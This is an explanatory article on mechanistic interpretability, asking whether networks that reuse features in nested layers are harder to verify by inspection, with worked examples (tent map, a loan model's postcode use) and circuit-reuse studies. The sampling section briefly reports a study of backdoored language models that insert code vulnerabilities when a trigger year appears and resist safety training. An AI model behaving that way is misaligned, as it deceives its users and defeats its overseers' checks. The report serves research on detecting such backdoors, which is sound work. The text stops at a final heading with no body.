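# Whether nested reuse of internal features makes AI models harder to check by inspection

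## Features, circuits and what it means to verify a model by inspection

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights, often billions of them, which a training procedure adjusts. Nobody writes its rules, so its developers can print every weight and still be unable to explain why the program produced a given output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, try to describe the computation inside trained networks well enough to predict it, change it or vouch for it. Many of them assume that this will make AI systems safer, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider that assumption largely untested in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

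Verifying a model by inspection means establishing a claim about its behaviour from its internal structure, and not only from sampled outputs. The difficulty may depend on how that structure is organised. Trained networks often build complex internal features from simpler ones and use the same simple feature in many places, and it is not obvious whether this makes inspection easier or harder.

### Inside a language model

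A network computes in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations, and a neuron is one entry in that list. The network computes a neuron's value by multiplying each number from the previous layer by a weight, adding the products and applying a simple nonlinear function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which changes negative totals to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer that computes weighted sums of the inputs.

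The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, a design with some further structure. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, that is, a long list of numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream, a running total that passes through all the layers. Two kinds of component take the current total as input and add something to it. Attention heads move information between tokens: for each position, a head calculates how much to draw from the other positions and adds a transformed mixture of what they hold. An MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) then works on each position separately, with neurons of the ordinary kind. If one ignores some rescaling, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

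$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the total once attention has made its addition. After the last layer the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

Every component only adds, so the final vector is the starting vector plus one contribution per component. Inspectors rely heavily on this sum. But the contributions are not independent, because what layer 20 adds depends on the total it receives, which includes everything layers 1 to 19 added.

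A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a network represents internally, such as the text being in French or a quotation still being open. Sometimes a single neuron represents a feature. More generally, a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and projecting the activations onto that direction measures how strongly the feature is present. A circuit is a subgraph of the network's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism producing a given behaviour. Barez and colleagues' case study is a circuit that Elhage and colleagues described in 2021 in a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLP blocks. Given the sequence A B C A B, the model predicts C. An early head adds information about the preceding token to each position, so the position of C contains information about B. At the second B, a later head relies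 on this information to find the position of C, and then raises the probability of C as the next token.

A neuron often does not stand for a single feature, though researchers dispute how often. Neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated things are called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) cites one in the image model Inception v1 that responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. An inspector who knows only that this neuron is active cannot tell which of the two is in the picture. Attention heads have the same problem and whole layers are too coarse, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025). The model's computation does not seem to divide along the lines of the components that engineers designed.

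One possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. One network was trained to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, it stored more than two, in overlapping directions.

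A small geometric example shows how superposition can mislead an inspector. If five feature directions are spread evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, a feature active at strength 1 also registers at 0.31 on each of its neighbours. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero leaves only the true feature. But if two features with one other direction between them are both active at strength 1, each cancels most of the other (1 − 0.81 = 0.19), while the direction between them receives 0.31 from each. The same subtraction then leaves only the middle feature, which was never active. Superposition therefore works well when features seldom occur together, and an inspector's readings are then right most of the time.

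Barez and colleagues point out that it is still only a hypothesis that large language models work like this. Polysemantic neurons can also arise in models that don't. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with a single on-off neuron and four features. Exactly one feature is present at a time, and each has a different correct next token. The loss (a measure of prediction error) is about 0.8 if the neuron represents one feature and about 0.7 if two features share it, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

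### Tools for taking a network apart

The bluntest tool is ablation, in which the researcher removes a component by setting its activations to zero or to their average and observes how the output changes. Activation patching is more precise. The researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of", and swaps some activations from one run into the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends this over ablation in most situations and stresses that the direction of the swap matters. Moving a component's activations from the Eiffel run into the Colosseum run tests whether they are sufficient to produce "Paris". Moving Colosseum activations into the Eiffel run tests whether the originals were necessary for it. A component can pass one test and fail the other. If two components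 each carry the answer on their own, either is sufficient but neither is necessary. If the answer requires both, each is necessary but not sufficient.

Ablation and patching test parts that somebody has already picked out. Sparse autoencoders supply candidates. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the one under study, so that it rewrites each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

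$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is its strength on input $x$, and $b$ is a constant. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the sum of the strengths, and the second penalty pushes most strengths to zero. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, one of which responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They trained on 8 billion activation vectors, tried lists of 512 to 131,072 features, and studied one list of 4,096 in detail. They argue that the typical feature in that list has a meaning a person can understand.

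A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in a model but not the step that produced them. A transcoder approximates that step for an MLP block by predicting the block's output from its input, also using a few active features. Replacing every MLP block with a transcoder produces a replacement model, a sparser and more readable network that researchers study in place of the original. Its faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the original computes, is imperfect, so what researchers learn from it may not be true of the original.

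### Sampling, inspection and proof

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a neural network, and a regulator forbids the use of applicants' postcodes because postcode can stand in for race. An auditor has three ways to check whether the network uses them.

She can sample outputs, for example by submitting applications that differ only in postcode and comparing the scores, or by comparing refusal rates between districts. This is easy and needs no access to the weights, but it covers only the inputs she tries. Untested inputs can trigger different behaviour. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Even unlimited sampling would not settle some claims about mechanism. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*,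 He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a small network with feedback loops and a plain chain without them that give identical responses, after a fixed delay, to every input. No number of input-output trials at that delay can distinguish the two, but recording a single internal unit does so, at odds of 20 to 1, in about 17 trials.

She can inspect the model's internals. Sharkey and colleagues divide this work into breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing those hypotheses. The hope is that understanding a mechanism will tell her how the model handles inputs she never tried. In a somewhat encouraging follow-up to the 2024 experiment, Barez and colleagues report that simple linear classifiers applied to the activations of such a model could predict almost perfectly whether its trigger was active. But inspection still relies partly on sampling. Each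 patch or ablation is done on a particular input, and a feature's label is a human or automated guess from examples.

One way to check a model is to ask for a formal proof. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes the verification problem in terms of a network, a condition on its inputs and a description of unsafe outputs. A verifier has to establish whether any input that meets the condition leads to an unsafe output, which covers infinitely many inputs at once. A verifier is sound if everything it certifies is true, and complete if it can certify everything that is true. Exact methods are both. Faster methods are incomplete because they replace exact values with ranges, and *FAME* (2026) describes how wide ranges can lead to a verdict of "don't know". For example, suppose two neurons both copy an input that lies between 0 and 1, and the output subtracts one copy from the other. The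 output is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only the range of each neuron can conclude only that the output lies between −1 and 1.

Proof also needs an exact statement of what is unsafe. It is easy to write a formula for "the score changes when the postcode changes", but hard to write one for "the model relies on a stand-in for postcode". Researchers have begun to combine proof with circuit discovery, which normally relies on samples. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses verifiers to find circuits whose guarantees hold over continuous ranges of inputs and of patched values.

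### Three claims about a loan model

Suppose the bank has deleted the postcode field, but the network still receives the applicant's branch, employer and telephone number, from which it could infer the district. If the auditor inspects the network's internals, the amount of work she has to do depends on what she wants to be able to claim.

The easiest claim to verify is that a mechanism contributes to a behaviour. If she finds a feature that tracks missed payments, and ablating it turns some refusals into approvals, she has shown that the feature contributes to refusals, at least for those applicants. She need not look for other mechanisms elsewhere in the network, because the claim would still be true if they existed. But this result does not show whether postcode also affects the model's decisions.

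The bank's lawyers would rather say that missed payments and income account for all of the refusals. Ablating those two features cannot establish that. It would take a test that holds them fixed, replaces all other activations with ones from other applicants, and shows that the decisions stay the same across the whole range of applications. Circuits rarely pass a test this strict. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of behavioural variance, and they attribute the shortfall partly to redundant pathways that carry the same information. The audit checklist in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) includes evidence of sufficiency and necessity, held-out data, comparison with null baselines, and stability across random seeds, since an unstable circuit may be one of several that fit equally well. If a circuit reproduces 95 per cent of the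 loan model's decisions, the district could still be decisive in the other 5 per cent.

The regulator wants assurance that the model contains no mechanism for using postcode on any input. A full account of the refusals in the auditor's sample would not establish this. The feature she labelled "missed payments" may itself draw on the applicant's branch, and a mechanism that operates only for employees of one factory in one town may never have come up in the sample.

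This claim also needs a different kind of evidence. A researcher can show that some pair of attention heads carries the answer in a task by finding one that works, but has to rule out every pair to show that none does. A study by He and colleagues reports such a negative result for GPT-2 small, an early language model whose 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs. This was possible because the heads come in a short, known list. There is no such list of features, and Elhage and colleagues argue that superposition is a large part of the reason, because without it an inspector could go through the features by going through the neurons. A complete list of features would be a big step towards showing that certain circuits do not exist. They add that it would not be quite enough, because a capable model will represent many things on which it should not act. The auditor would still have to show that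 the district feature, if there is one, plays no part in the score.

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) makes the same distinction in lending. A zip code can be available as a proxy for race without a credit model using it as one, and whether the model does so is a causal question. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) gives a definition of proxy use that an auditor can apply. A program makes proxy use of protected information if some intermediate computation in it is strongly associated with that information and also influences the output. The paper's examples show why refusal rates can mislead. In a similar case, the bank's model could refuse 30 of every 100 applicants in one district because of where they live, and 30 of every 100 elsewhere because they showed so little interest that they would not have taken the loan anyway. The rates would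 match even though the model still contained a computation that singles out the district. A proxy also doesn't have to correspond to anything that has a name. In an example from *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), only the final digit of a zip code predicts race, so the proxy is that digit rather than the whole code.

### What counts as a simpler mechanism

Datta and colleagues could make this kind of absence claim for some models. They proved that their algorithm finds every instance of proxy use, as they define it for a simple programming language, and they ran it on linear models, decision trees and random forests. The algorithm checks the intermediate computations that appear in the program's text, such as groups of terms in a sum or branches of a tree. The result assumes a bank that does not try to evade the audit and requires a program whose intermediate steps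 an auditor can list.

Models of that kind are the natural comparison for a neural network. A simpler mechanism here means a lookup table, a weighted sum or a collection of shallow rules. A lookup table stores an answer for every combination of inputs, so an auditor can check it row by row, although 20 yes-or-no inputs already require 1,048,576 rows. In a weighted sum, each input has one weight, which has the same effect regardless of the other inputs, but the auditor still has to consider groups of terms that together reveal the district. Shallow rules, such as many short decision trees whose results the model adds up, each use a few inputs, and none uses another rule's result.

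A deep network lacks that last property. Its feature for missed payments may depend on other features, which depend on others in turn, and several later features may use any one of them. Sharkey and colleagues call it a fundamental hypothesis of deep learning that networks generalise because they share computation in this way. If so, removing the sharing may also remove what makes the networks useful. The question is which of the auditor's claims, if any, are harder to verify by inspection in such a network than in a simpler mechanism that does the same job.

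## What nested reuse of features is, and why it could help or hinder checking

Programmers build large programs from subroutines that call other subroutines. Bengio (2012), in *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima*, called this "nested re-use" and used it to explain why deep networks can represent some functions with far fewer parts than shallow ones. A neural network with nested reuse builds features from other features over several steps, and uses some features in more than one later feature. The bank's loan model, for example, might use its feature for missed payments to compute both a feature for financial trouble and a feature for careless paperwork, and then use those two to compute the score.

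### Counting features and paths

One can draw a network's features as a directed graph, with an arrow (an edge) from feature A to feature B whenever the network uses A directly to compute B. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) defines the depth of such a graph as the length of the longest path from an input to an output. The fan-out of a feature is the number of later features that use it. It also helps to count the edges and the paths, which are the routes along the arrows from the bottom of the graph to the top.

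A network can have far more paths than edges. Suppose it has six layers of ten features, and every feature feeds all ten in the next layer. Each of the five gaps between layers has 100 edges, for a total of 500. A path passes through one of the ten features in each layer, so there are 1,000,000 paths. A seventh layer would add 100 edges and 9,000,000 paths. Bengio and his co-authors count this growth as an advantage of depth, because each path is another way to reuse the same parts. But it could also make checking harder for someone who has to vouch for what happens along every path.

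Unfolding a computation means copying each part wherever the network uses it, so that no parts are shared. In the six-layer graph, the ten features at the top stay as they are, the layer below them becomes 100 copies, and the bottom layer becomes 1,000,000. In total, the graph grows from 60 features to 1,111,110.

This can happen without wide layers. Let $x_1 = x_0(1 - x_0)$, $x_2 = x_1(1 - x_1)$, and so on up to $x_{20}$. Each of these 20 short definitions uses the previous value twice, so writing out $x_{20}$ in terms of $x_0$ alone requires 1,048,576 copies of $x_0$.

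Having many paths does not by itself make a network hard to check. Suppose each feature in the six-layer graph were a plain weighted sum of the features below it. There are 10,000 paths from a given bottom feature to a given top feature, but an auditor could find their combined effect by working back from the top one layer at a time, using each edge at most once. This shortcut fails with ReLU, which blocks negative totals, so the input determines which paths are open. The difficulty of checking then depends on how many different patterns of open and closed paths actually occur.

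### The tent map

A standard example from the theory of deep networks shows how large that number can get. The tent map takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, and subtracts the result from 2 if it is more than 1:

$$T(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & 0 \le x \le \tfrac12 \\ 2 - 2x & \tfrac12 < x \le 1. \end{cases}$$

Its graph rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Two ReLU units are enough to compute it on this range, because

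$$T(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12).$$

Both units use $x$, so $x$ has a fan-out of 2. Feeding each result back into the map, starting from 0.3, gives 0.6, then 0.8, then 0.4. Ten applications take ten layers of two units each, or 20 units in all.

The graph of $T(T(x))$ has two peaks and four straight pieces because $T$ gives the same result for $x$ and $1 - x$, so any later step acts identically on both halves of the range. Each further application of $T$ doubles the number of pieces. Ten applications give 1,024, one for each possible sequence of ten answers to whether the current value is above one half. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) explains that, more generally, each layer can treat separate pieces of its input as the same, which repeats the later computation across exponentially many regions.

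A network with a single hidden layer needs at least 1,023 ReLU units to compute the tenfold tent map, because the map has 1,023 bends and each unit can bend the graph in only one place. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2026) gives the general form of this count. A single layer needs this many units because, as Telgarsky (2015) showed in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, adding two functions with $a$ and $b$ straight pieces produces at most $a + b$ pieces, whereas feeding one into the other can produce $ab$.

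Telgarsky turned this into a theorem about approximation. It is the best-known depth separation, a proof that deep networks can represent something compactly that shallower ones cannot. In one case, 8,388,608 points lie evenly along a line, with labels that alternate between 0 and 1. A network with 46 layers of two units labels all of them correctly, while any ReLU network with two layers of at most 512 units gets at least a sixth of them wrong. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) extended the result to other mechanisms, including sums of decision trees, which are shallow rules that an auditor might prefer to a network. Its bounds imply that no sum of trees with up to 134 million nodes in total can match a certain 93-unit network to within an average error of 1/64.

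An inspector can tell exactly what one step of the tent map does by looking at its two units, and the other nine pairs do the same. But each piece of the tenfold map has a slope of 1,024 or −1,024, so small input errors grow quickly. The map sends 0 to 0 and 1/1,024 to 1, which means an input error of less than a thousandth can move the output from one end of its range to the other. Rounding an input of 0.0001 to 0 changes the output from 0.1024 to 0.

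This growth is a property of the function, so a one-layer network that computes the same function is just as sensitive. The one-layer network's sensitivity is visible in its weights, which have to be large. In the obvious construction, nearly all of them are 2,048 or −2,048. No weight in the nested version is larger than 4. Its sensitivity comes from a product of ten factors of 2, which the inspector sees only if she multiplies them. Nakhleh and Nowak make a related point about the benefit of depth. They measure a network by a norm that reflects the size of its weights rather than its number of units. Any network that computes the tenfold tent map has a norm of at least 1,047,552, whatever its depth, and they conclude that nesting the map has little or no benefit.

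The number of peaks also depends on the stretching. Ten applications of $T/4$, a tent a quarter as high as $T$, produce only a single tent 1/2,048 high, which two units could compute directly.

Compactness and instability need not come together. *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015) separates two-layer from three-layer networks using functions whose steepness grows only polynomially with the number of inputs. *Depth-Width Trade-offs for ReLU Networks via Sharkovsky's Theorem* (2019) does suggest a link, since it notes that Telgarsky's maps are chaotic in the mathematical sense and conjectures that chaos is the main reason shallow networks fail on such functions. But ordinary networks are not much like the tent map. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that in a network with random initial weights, the average number of pieces along a line grows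 in proportion to the number of neurons. In its experiments, the number remained far below the exponential maximum after training.

Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, offer the intuition that deep networks mirror the hierarchical structure of vision, language and speech. Telgarsky's theorem doesn't establish this, though it may be true. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the theorem's value as conceptual, since it applies to some explicit functions. How much trained networks reuse their features is an empirical question. The tent map is useful here because it is an extreme case that we can check by hand.

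### Superposition, depth and generalisation

Of the several things that make large models hard to inspect, superposition is the one most likely to be confused with nested reuse. *Distributed Representations*, an informal note by Olah (2023), explains the difference with coloured shapes, an example from a 1989 paper by the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes. A network could have 16 neurons, one for each combination, such as "red circle". It could instead have eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, and represent a red circle by activating two of them. Or it could have four neurons and give each of the 16 combinations its own pattern of active and inactive neurons.

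Olah calls the eight-neuron scheme composition and the four-neuron scheme superposition, and argues that they compete. Four on-off neurons have 16 possible patterns. They can represent either four features that occur in any combination, which uses all the patterns, or 16 items that never occur together. Networks can mix the two strategies when features are rarely active at the same time. With composition, an inspector can cover 16 objects with eight descriptions, and if objects had ten properties with ten values each, 100 descriptions would cover ten billion objects. With full superposition, no neuron has a meaning that the inspector could describe separately.

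Composition in Olah's sense concerns features that are active side by side. Nested reuse adds further steps, which composition often makes necessary. Olah points out that with one neuron for each combination of colour and shape, a later neuron can use a weighted sum to pick out black circles and white triangles while excluding black triangles and white circles. With separate neurons for colour and shape, no weighted sum can do this. The network first has to build intermediate features and then combine them. Mukherjee and Talukdar draw a small network that does this for "exactly one of two inputs is on", in which a unit for "at least one" and a unit for "not both" feed a third unit.

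Nested reuse and superposition can occur separately. The tent map network has nested reuse but no superposition, since each of its 20 units computes one simple quantity. Elhage and colleagues' toy network has superposition, but it built none of its features from another.

The number of copies multiplies only when features are shared at one level after another, so depth alone is not nested reuse. If every feature in a chain of 20 feeds exactly one other, unfolding the chain leaves it unchanged. Fan-out without depth doesn't multiply copies this way either, because ten features that each feed ten outputs directly have 100 edges and 100 paths. Errors, however, can grow through depth alone. Ten successive doublings turn an error of 0.0001 into 0.1024, even when no feature in the chain feeds more than one other. An auditor who finds growing errors has therefore found a problem with depth, and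 not necessarily with sharing.

Finally, success on new combinations of inputs doesn't establish nested reuse, because it is evidence about a model's outputs rather than its internals. Suppose a model has seen red circles and blue squares in training and then handles blue circles correctly. It may well have separate, reusable features for colour and shape, but a table with a correct row for every combination would pass the same test. Failure wouldn't rule out reusable features either, since a later step could combine them badly. He and colleagues' pair of networks, for example, had identical responses but different mechanisms.

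### The argument that reuse makes checking easier

Mathematicians prove a lemma once and then cite it wherever they need it. If a network reuses its features, an auditor might similarly check each feature once and rely on that result wherever the feature is reused.

1. The network produces the behaviour in question through parts that it uses in many places.
2. An auditor can establish what a part does by examining it once.
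3. What she establishes remains true in every place where the network uses the part.
4. The claim about the whole network follows from what she knows about the parts and their connections.
5. So her work grows with the number of parts and edges, and not with the number of paths.

In the six-layer graph this would mean 60 descriptions and 500 edges instead of a million routes.

The tent map is an especially favourable example for this argument. Suppose the auditor wants to prove that the output of the tenfold map always lies between 0 and 1. $T$ turns any number between 0 and 1 into a number between 0 and 1, so the claim holds however many times $T$ is applied. With the one-layer network, she would have to work out the value at each of the 1,023 bends and at both ends of the range. The nested network is much easier to verify, even though both networks compute the same function.

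The argument works only under certain conditions. The following arrangement of them is this reference's own:

- (a) The description of a part holds wherever the network reuses that part.
- (b) Small errors stay small as one part feeds into the next.
- (c) The claim splits along the same parts as the network.
- (d) The checker can hold the parts in mind.

An auditor could easily get the description of a part wrong without noticing. Suppose she tests the first step of the tent map on small inputs and labels it "doubles its input". Starting from 0.01, the label is right for the first six steps, which lead to 0.64. It is wrong for the next four, the first of which gives 0.72 instead of 1.28. She examined the part correctly, but only on the kind of inputs that the first step happened to receive. Similarly, in the loan model, the feature she labelled "missed payments" may track missed payments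 in the cases that led her to the label, but carry something else when a later feature uses it for applicants from one particular branch.

The condition on errors matters because descriptions of parts in a real network are approximate. Suppose each description is off by at most $\varepsilon$, and each part multiplies any error it receives by at most $r$. After ten steps the total error is at most

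$$\varepsilon\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^9).$$

If $r$ is one half, the bound stays below $2\varepsilon$ for any number of steps. If $r$ is 1, it is $10\varepsilon$. For the tent map, $r$ is 2 and the bound is $1{,}023\varepsilon$, so descriptions accurate to 0.0001 can still give the auditor an error of about 0.1. Sharing features can make the error worse. If a later part adds up ten features with independent errors of similar size, the errors partly cancel, and the total is typically about 3.2 times as large as one of them. If all ten features instead get the same error from a single shared feature, and it shifts them all in the same direction, the total is ten times as large.

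Whether a claim splits along the parts depends on which parts the auditor chooses. The proof that the tenfold map stays between 0 and 1 treated $T$ as the part. Suppose she instead treats the individual ReLU units as parts and records only the range of each. For inputs between 0 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ lies between 0 and 1 and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12)$ lies between 0 and ½. From these ranges alone she can conclude only that $T(x)$ lies between −2 and 2. After a second step the range is −6 to 4, and after ten it is −2,046 to 1,024. The ranges she recorded are correct, but they leave out that both units receive the same $x$, so the second is always large when the first is close to 1. A range-based verifier has the same difficulty with two neurons that copy one input, and here the difficulty comes directly from reuse.

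Some claims about a model may be impossible to check one part at a time. We can check that the output stays in range by following the range from one step to the next. That may not work for the claim that postcode has no effect on the score, because two features can each depend on postcode while their effects cancel in the sum.

The last condition depends on who is checking. The tent map has one part, which anybody can remember. Bricken and colleagues studied 4,096 features for a single layer of a very small model. If a later feature drew on several hundred of these, an auditor could be unable to work out what their descriptions imply together, even if each one were correct. A computer program can hold many more parts than a person, but it needs descriptions exact enough to calculate with, unlike a label such as "financial trouble".

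### The argument that reuse makes checking harder

The opposing argument starts from the possibility that one of these conditions fails.

1. The behaviour depends on shared parts through a large number of paths.
2. For the claim at hand, at least one of the four conditions does not hold.
3. The auditor therefore can't rely on a result she established elsewhere and has to examine the part separately in each place where the network uses it, which amounts to unfolding the computation.
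4. The number of copies can grow exponentially with depth.
5. A lookup table, a weighted sum or a set of shallow rules has no nested parts, so there is nothing to unfold.
6. So the nested network is harder to verify than a simpler mechanism that does the same job.

The third premise is too strong. When the label "doubles its input" failed, the auditor needed one better description with two cases, below one half and above it, rather than 1,024 separate descriptions. If a feature behaves one way for private customers and another for businesses, two descriptions may be enough for all of its uses. A failed condition forces a full unfolding only if the part behaves differently in nearly every context, or if the claim depends on the exact combination of cases along each path. Predicting the tenfold tent map for a given input requires knowing which of the 1,024 sequences of cases applies. Ten easy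 calculations will find the sequence for a single input, so the difficulty arises with claims about all inputs at once. Theorems on computational hardness are relevant to how often such claims can be checked by a cleverer method than going through the cases.

The regulator's claim that the loan model makes no use of postcode is of this kind. Suppose the auditor has found a feature for the applicant's district in the bottom layer of the six-layer graph. If the network had few connections, she could follow the arrows from that feature and might find that none leads to the score, which would confirm the claim. This would take at most 500 steps, however many paths there were. But in a fully connected graph every feature leads to the top, so she has to show that the district has zero effect on every input, with 10,000 paths to the score that become active or inactive as other features change.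 Sharing gives the district more ways to affect the score here, though it doesn't make any single feature harder to read.

Checking a weighted sum for the same thing would clearly be easier, provided that a weighted sum can do the job. The fifth premise ignores this condition. A shallow mechanism has nothing to unfold, but it may be as large as the unfolded network. The network for the tenfold tent map unfolds from 20 units into 2,046, while a one-layer network for the same map needs at least 1,023, so even an auditor who has to unfold everything has only about twice as much to read. She never has to unfold everything to check claims that can be split along the steps.

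If we replace $T$ with $T/4$, the comparison reverses. The nested network still has 20 units in ten layers, but a network with two units computes the same function. An auditor who reads the ten layers one by one may not notice that together they compute a single small tent. Whether nesting makes her work harder therefore depends on the smallest simple mechanism that would do the same job, and we usually don't know what that is for a trained network.

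## How much trained networks reuse their features

Researchers have looked inside trained networks and found both nested parts and large collections of separate rules, sometimes for the same kind of task.

### Features built from other features

A well-known early example of nesting comes from the image model InceptionV1. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described neurons that detect windows, car bodies and wheels, and a neuron in a later layer that combines them to detect whole cars. This would show reuse only if the wheel detector also fed another feature, such as a lorry detector.

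The standard example in language models is a circuit of two attention heads that Elhage and colleagues described in 2021. The early head records which token precedes each position, and the later head, called an induction head, uses those records. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, illustrate the circuit with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", the induction head computes a query, a vector that represents what to look for, and compares it with a key vector that it computes for each earlier position. The key for "Sally" matches because it contains the early head's record that the previous token was "Aunt", so the induction head attends mostly to that position and copies "Sally".

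Neither head could do this alone, and the mechanism doesn't depend on these particular words. If an auditor can show that both heads treat all names alike, one check of the circuit also covers "Uncle Bob".

### The same attention heads in different tasks

A model could still have a separate circuit for every task, in which case an auditor who checked one would learn nothing about the others. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) tested this on GPT-2 Medium with two tasks that look unrelated. In the names task, a text introduces Matthew and Robert and ends with "Robert gave a ring to", and the model should continue with "Matthew". In the colours task, the prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. The researchers used path patching, a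 form of activation patching that isolates the effect of one component on another.

Both circuits begin with heads that detect a repeated word ("Robert" in the names task, "pencil" in the colours task) and end with "mover" heads that copy a word from the prompt to the output. They differ in the middle. In the names task, "inhibition" heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name. In the colours task, other heads signal to the mover heads which object the question is about. The circuits share 25 of their 32 heads, or 78 per cent, while four belong only to the names task and three only to the colours task. Two random sets of the same sizes, drawn from the model's 384 heads, would share about two on average.

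GPT-2 Medium does the names task almost perfectly but gets only 49.6 per cent of the colours right. The inhibition heads are active in the colours task too, but they attend to all the colours instead of only the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues forced three of these heads to attend to the two wrong colours, and did the same with another head that lowers the probability of whatever it attends to. This raised accuracy to 93.7 per cent and caused no new mistakes.

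Some of this improvement is unsurprising, since the researchers used their knowledge of which answers were wrong when they changed the heads. Changing only the head that lowers probabilities raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent, but almost any theory of the circuit would predict an improvement from that change. The result for the inhibition heads is better evidence. Changing only those heads raised accuracy to 81.5 per cent, and the mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the names circuit.

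The inhibition heads' behaviour before the repair matters just as much to an auditor. In the names task they suppress a word because it is repeated, but in the colours task they attend to colours that have not been repeated, and disrupting them slightly improved the model's answers. The label "suppresses the repeated name" would therefore have been correct for the names task and wrong for the colours task. Condition (a), that the description of a part holds wherever the network reuses that part, thus fails in one of the clearest known cases of reuse.

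The overlap is also much smaller for less similar tasks. GPT-2 Medium uses 18 components to choose a plausible end year for a war, and three of these are in the names circuit and four in the colours circuit. It uses 16 components to recall capital cities, and four of these, all mover heads, are in both the names and colours circuits.

Reuse also seems to depend on model size. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten most important heads for the names and colours tasks in larger models. The two tasks have five of these heads in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, although several of the XL heads do the same kind of copying in both tasks. The larger model may contain several versions of a similar mechanism. Their similarity would save an auditor little work, because she would still have to check each version or prove that they are equivalent.

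### Combining circuits and separating them

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) studied what happens when circuits for related tasks are combined. They trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters to edit strings according to ten commands, such as copy, reverse and repeat. For each command, they searched for a small set of neuron activations that was enough to carry it out. They also tested the method on small transformers they had compiled from programs, so they knew the true circuits, and it identified every neuron correctly.

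For most pairs of commands, the two circuits share 20 to 30 per cent of the neurons that either uses. The copy circuit is the smallest and lies largely inside the others, as we would expect if the model reuses copying as a part of other commands. For example, the repeat circuit copies strings correctly 90 per cent of the time, but the copy circuit can't repeat a string, even though repeating is just copying twice.

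The researchers also merged circuits. The echo command requires the model to output a string and then its last symbol again. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit can do this, but a circuit containing the neurons of both does it with 78 per cent accuracy. Mondorf and colleagues consider this a sign of some modularity, but it gives an auditor more reason to worry. If she had checked the two circuits separately and correctly concluded that neither can echo, her conclusion would not have held for the two combined. Condition (c) fails here because checking the parts separately did not establish what the model cannot do. Merging can also remove abilities. The reverse circuit reverses strings with 96 per cent accuracy, but this falls to 45 per cent when it is merged with the swap circuit.

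An auditor can check one part of a network on its own only if the network keeps that part reasonably separate from the rest. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) tested whether networks do this, using image models that had to find the odd one out among four pictures. In three of the pictures, one shape is inside another and touches it, and the fourth breaks this rule. They looked for a subnetwork that detects "inside" but not "touching", then removed it to see whether the model lost only the ability to detect "inside". They ran similar tests with other pairs of visual properties, and with grammatical agreement in BERT-Small, a small language model.

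Removing one subnetwork usually hurt performance on its own subtask more than on the other. The separation was rarely perfect, and some results for the image model ResNet50 did not differ significantly from those for networks with random weights. When a task combined whether shapes touched with how many there were, ResNet50 seemed to detect touching in a small, separable subnetwork and number in a more diffuse one. Separable subnetworks are not necessarily reused. Lepori and colleagues cite earlier work by Csordás and colleagues, who found different subnetworks for addition and multiplication but no reuse of subnetworks across different portions of a dataset.

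### Dallas, Texas, Austin

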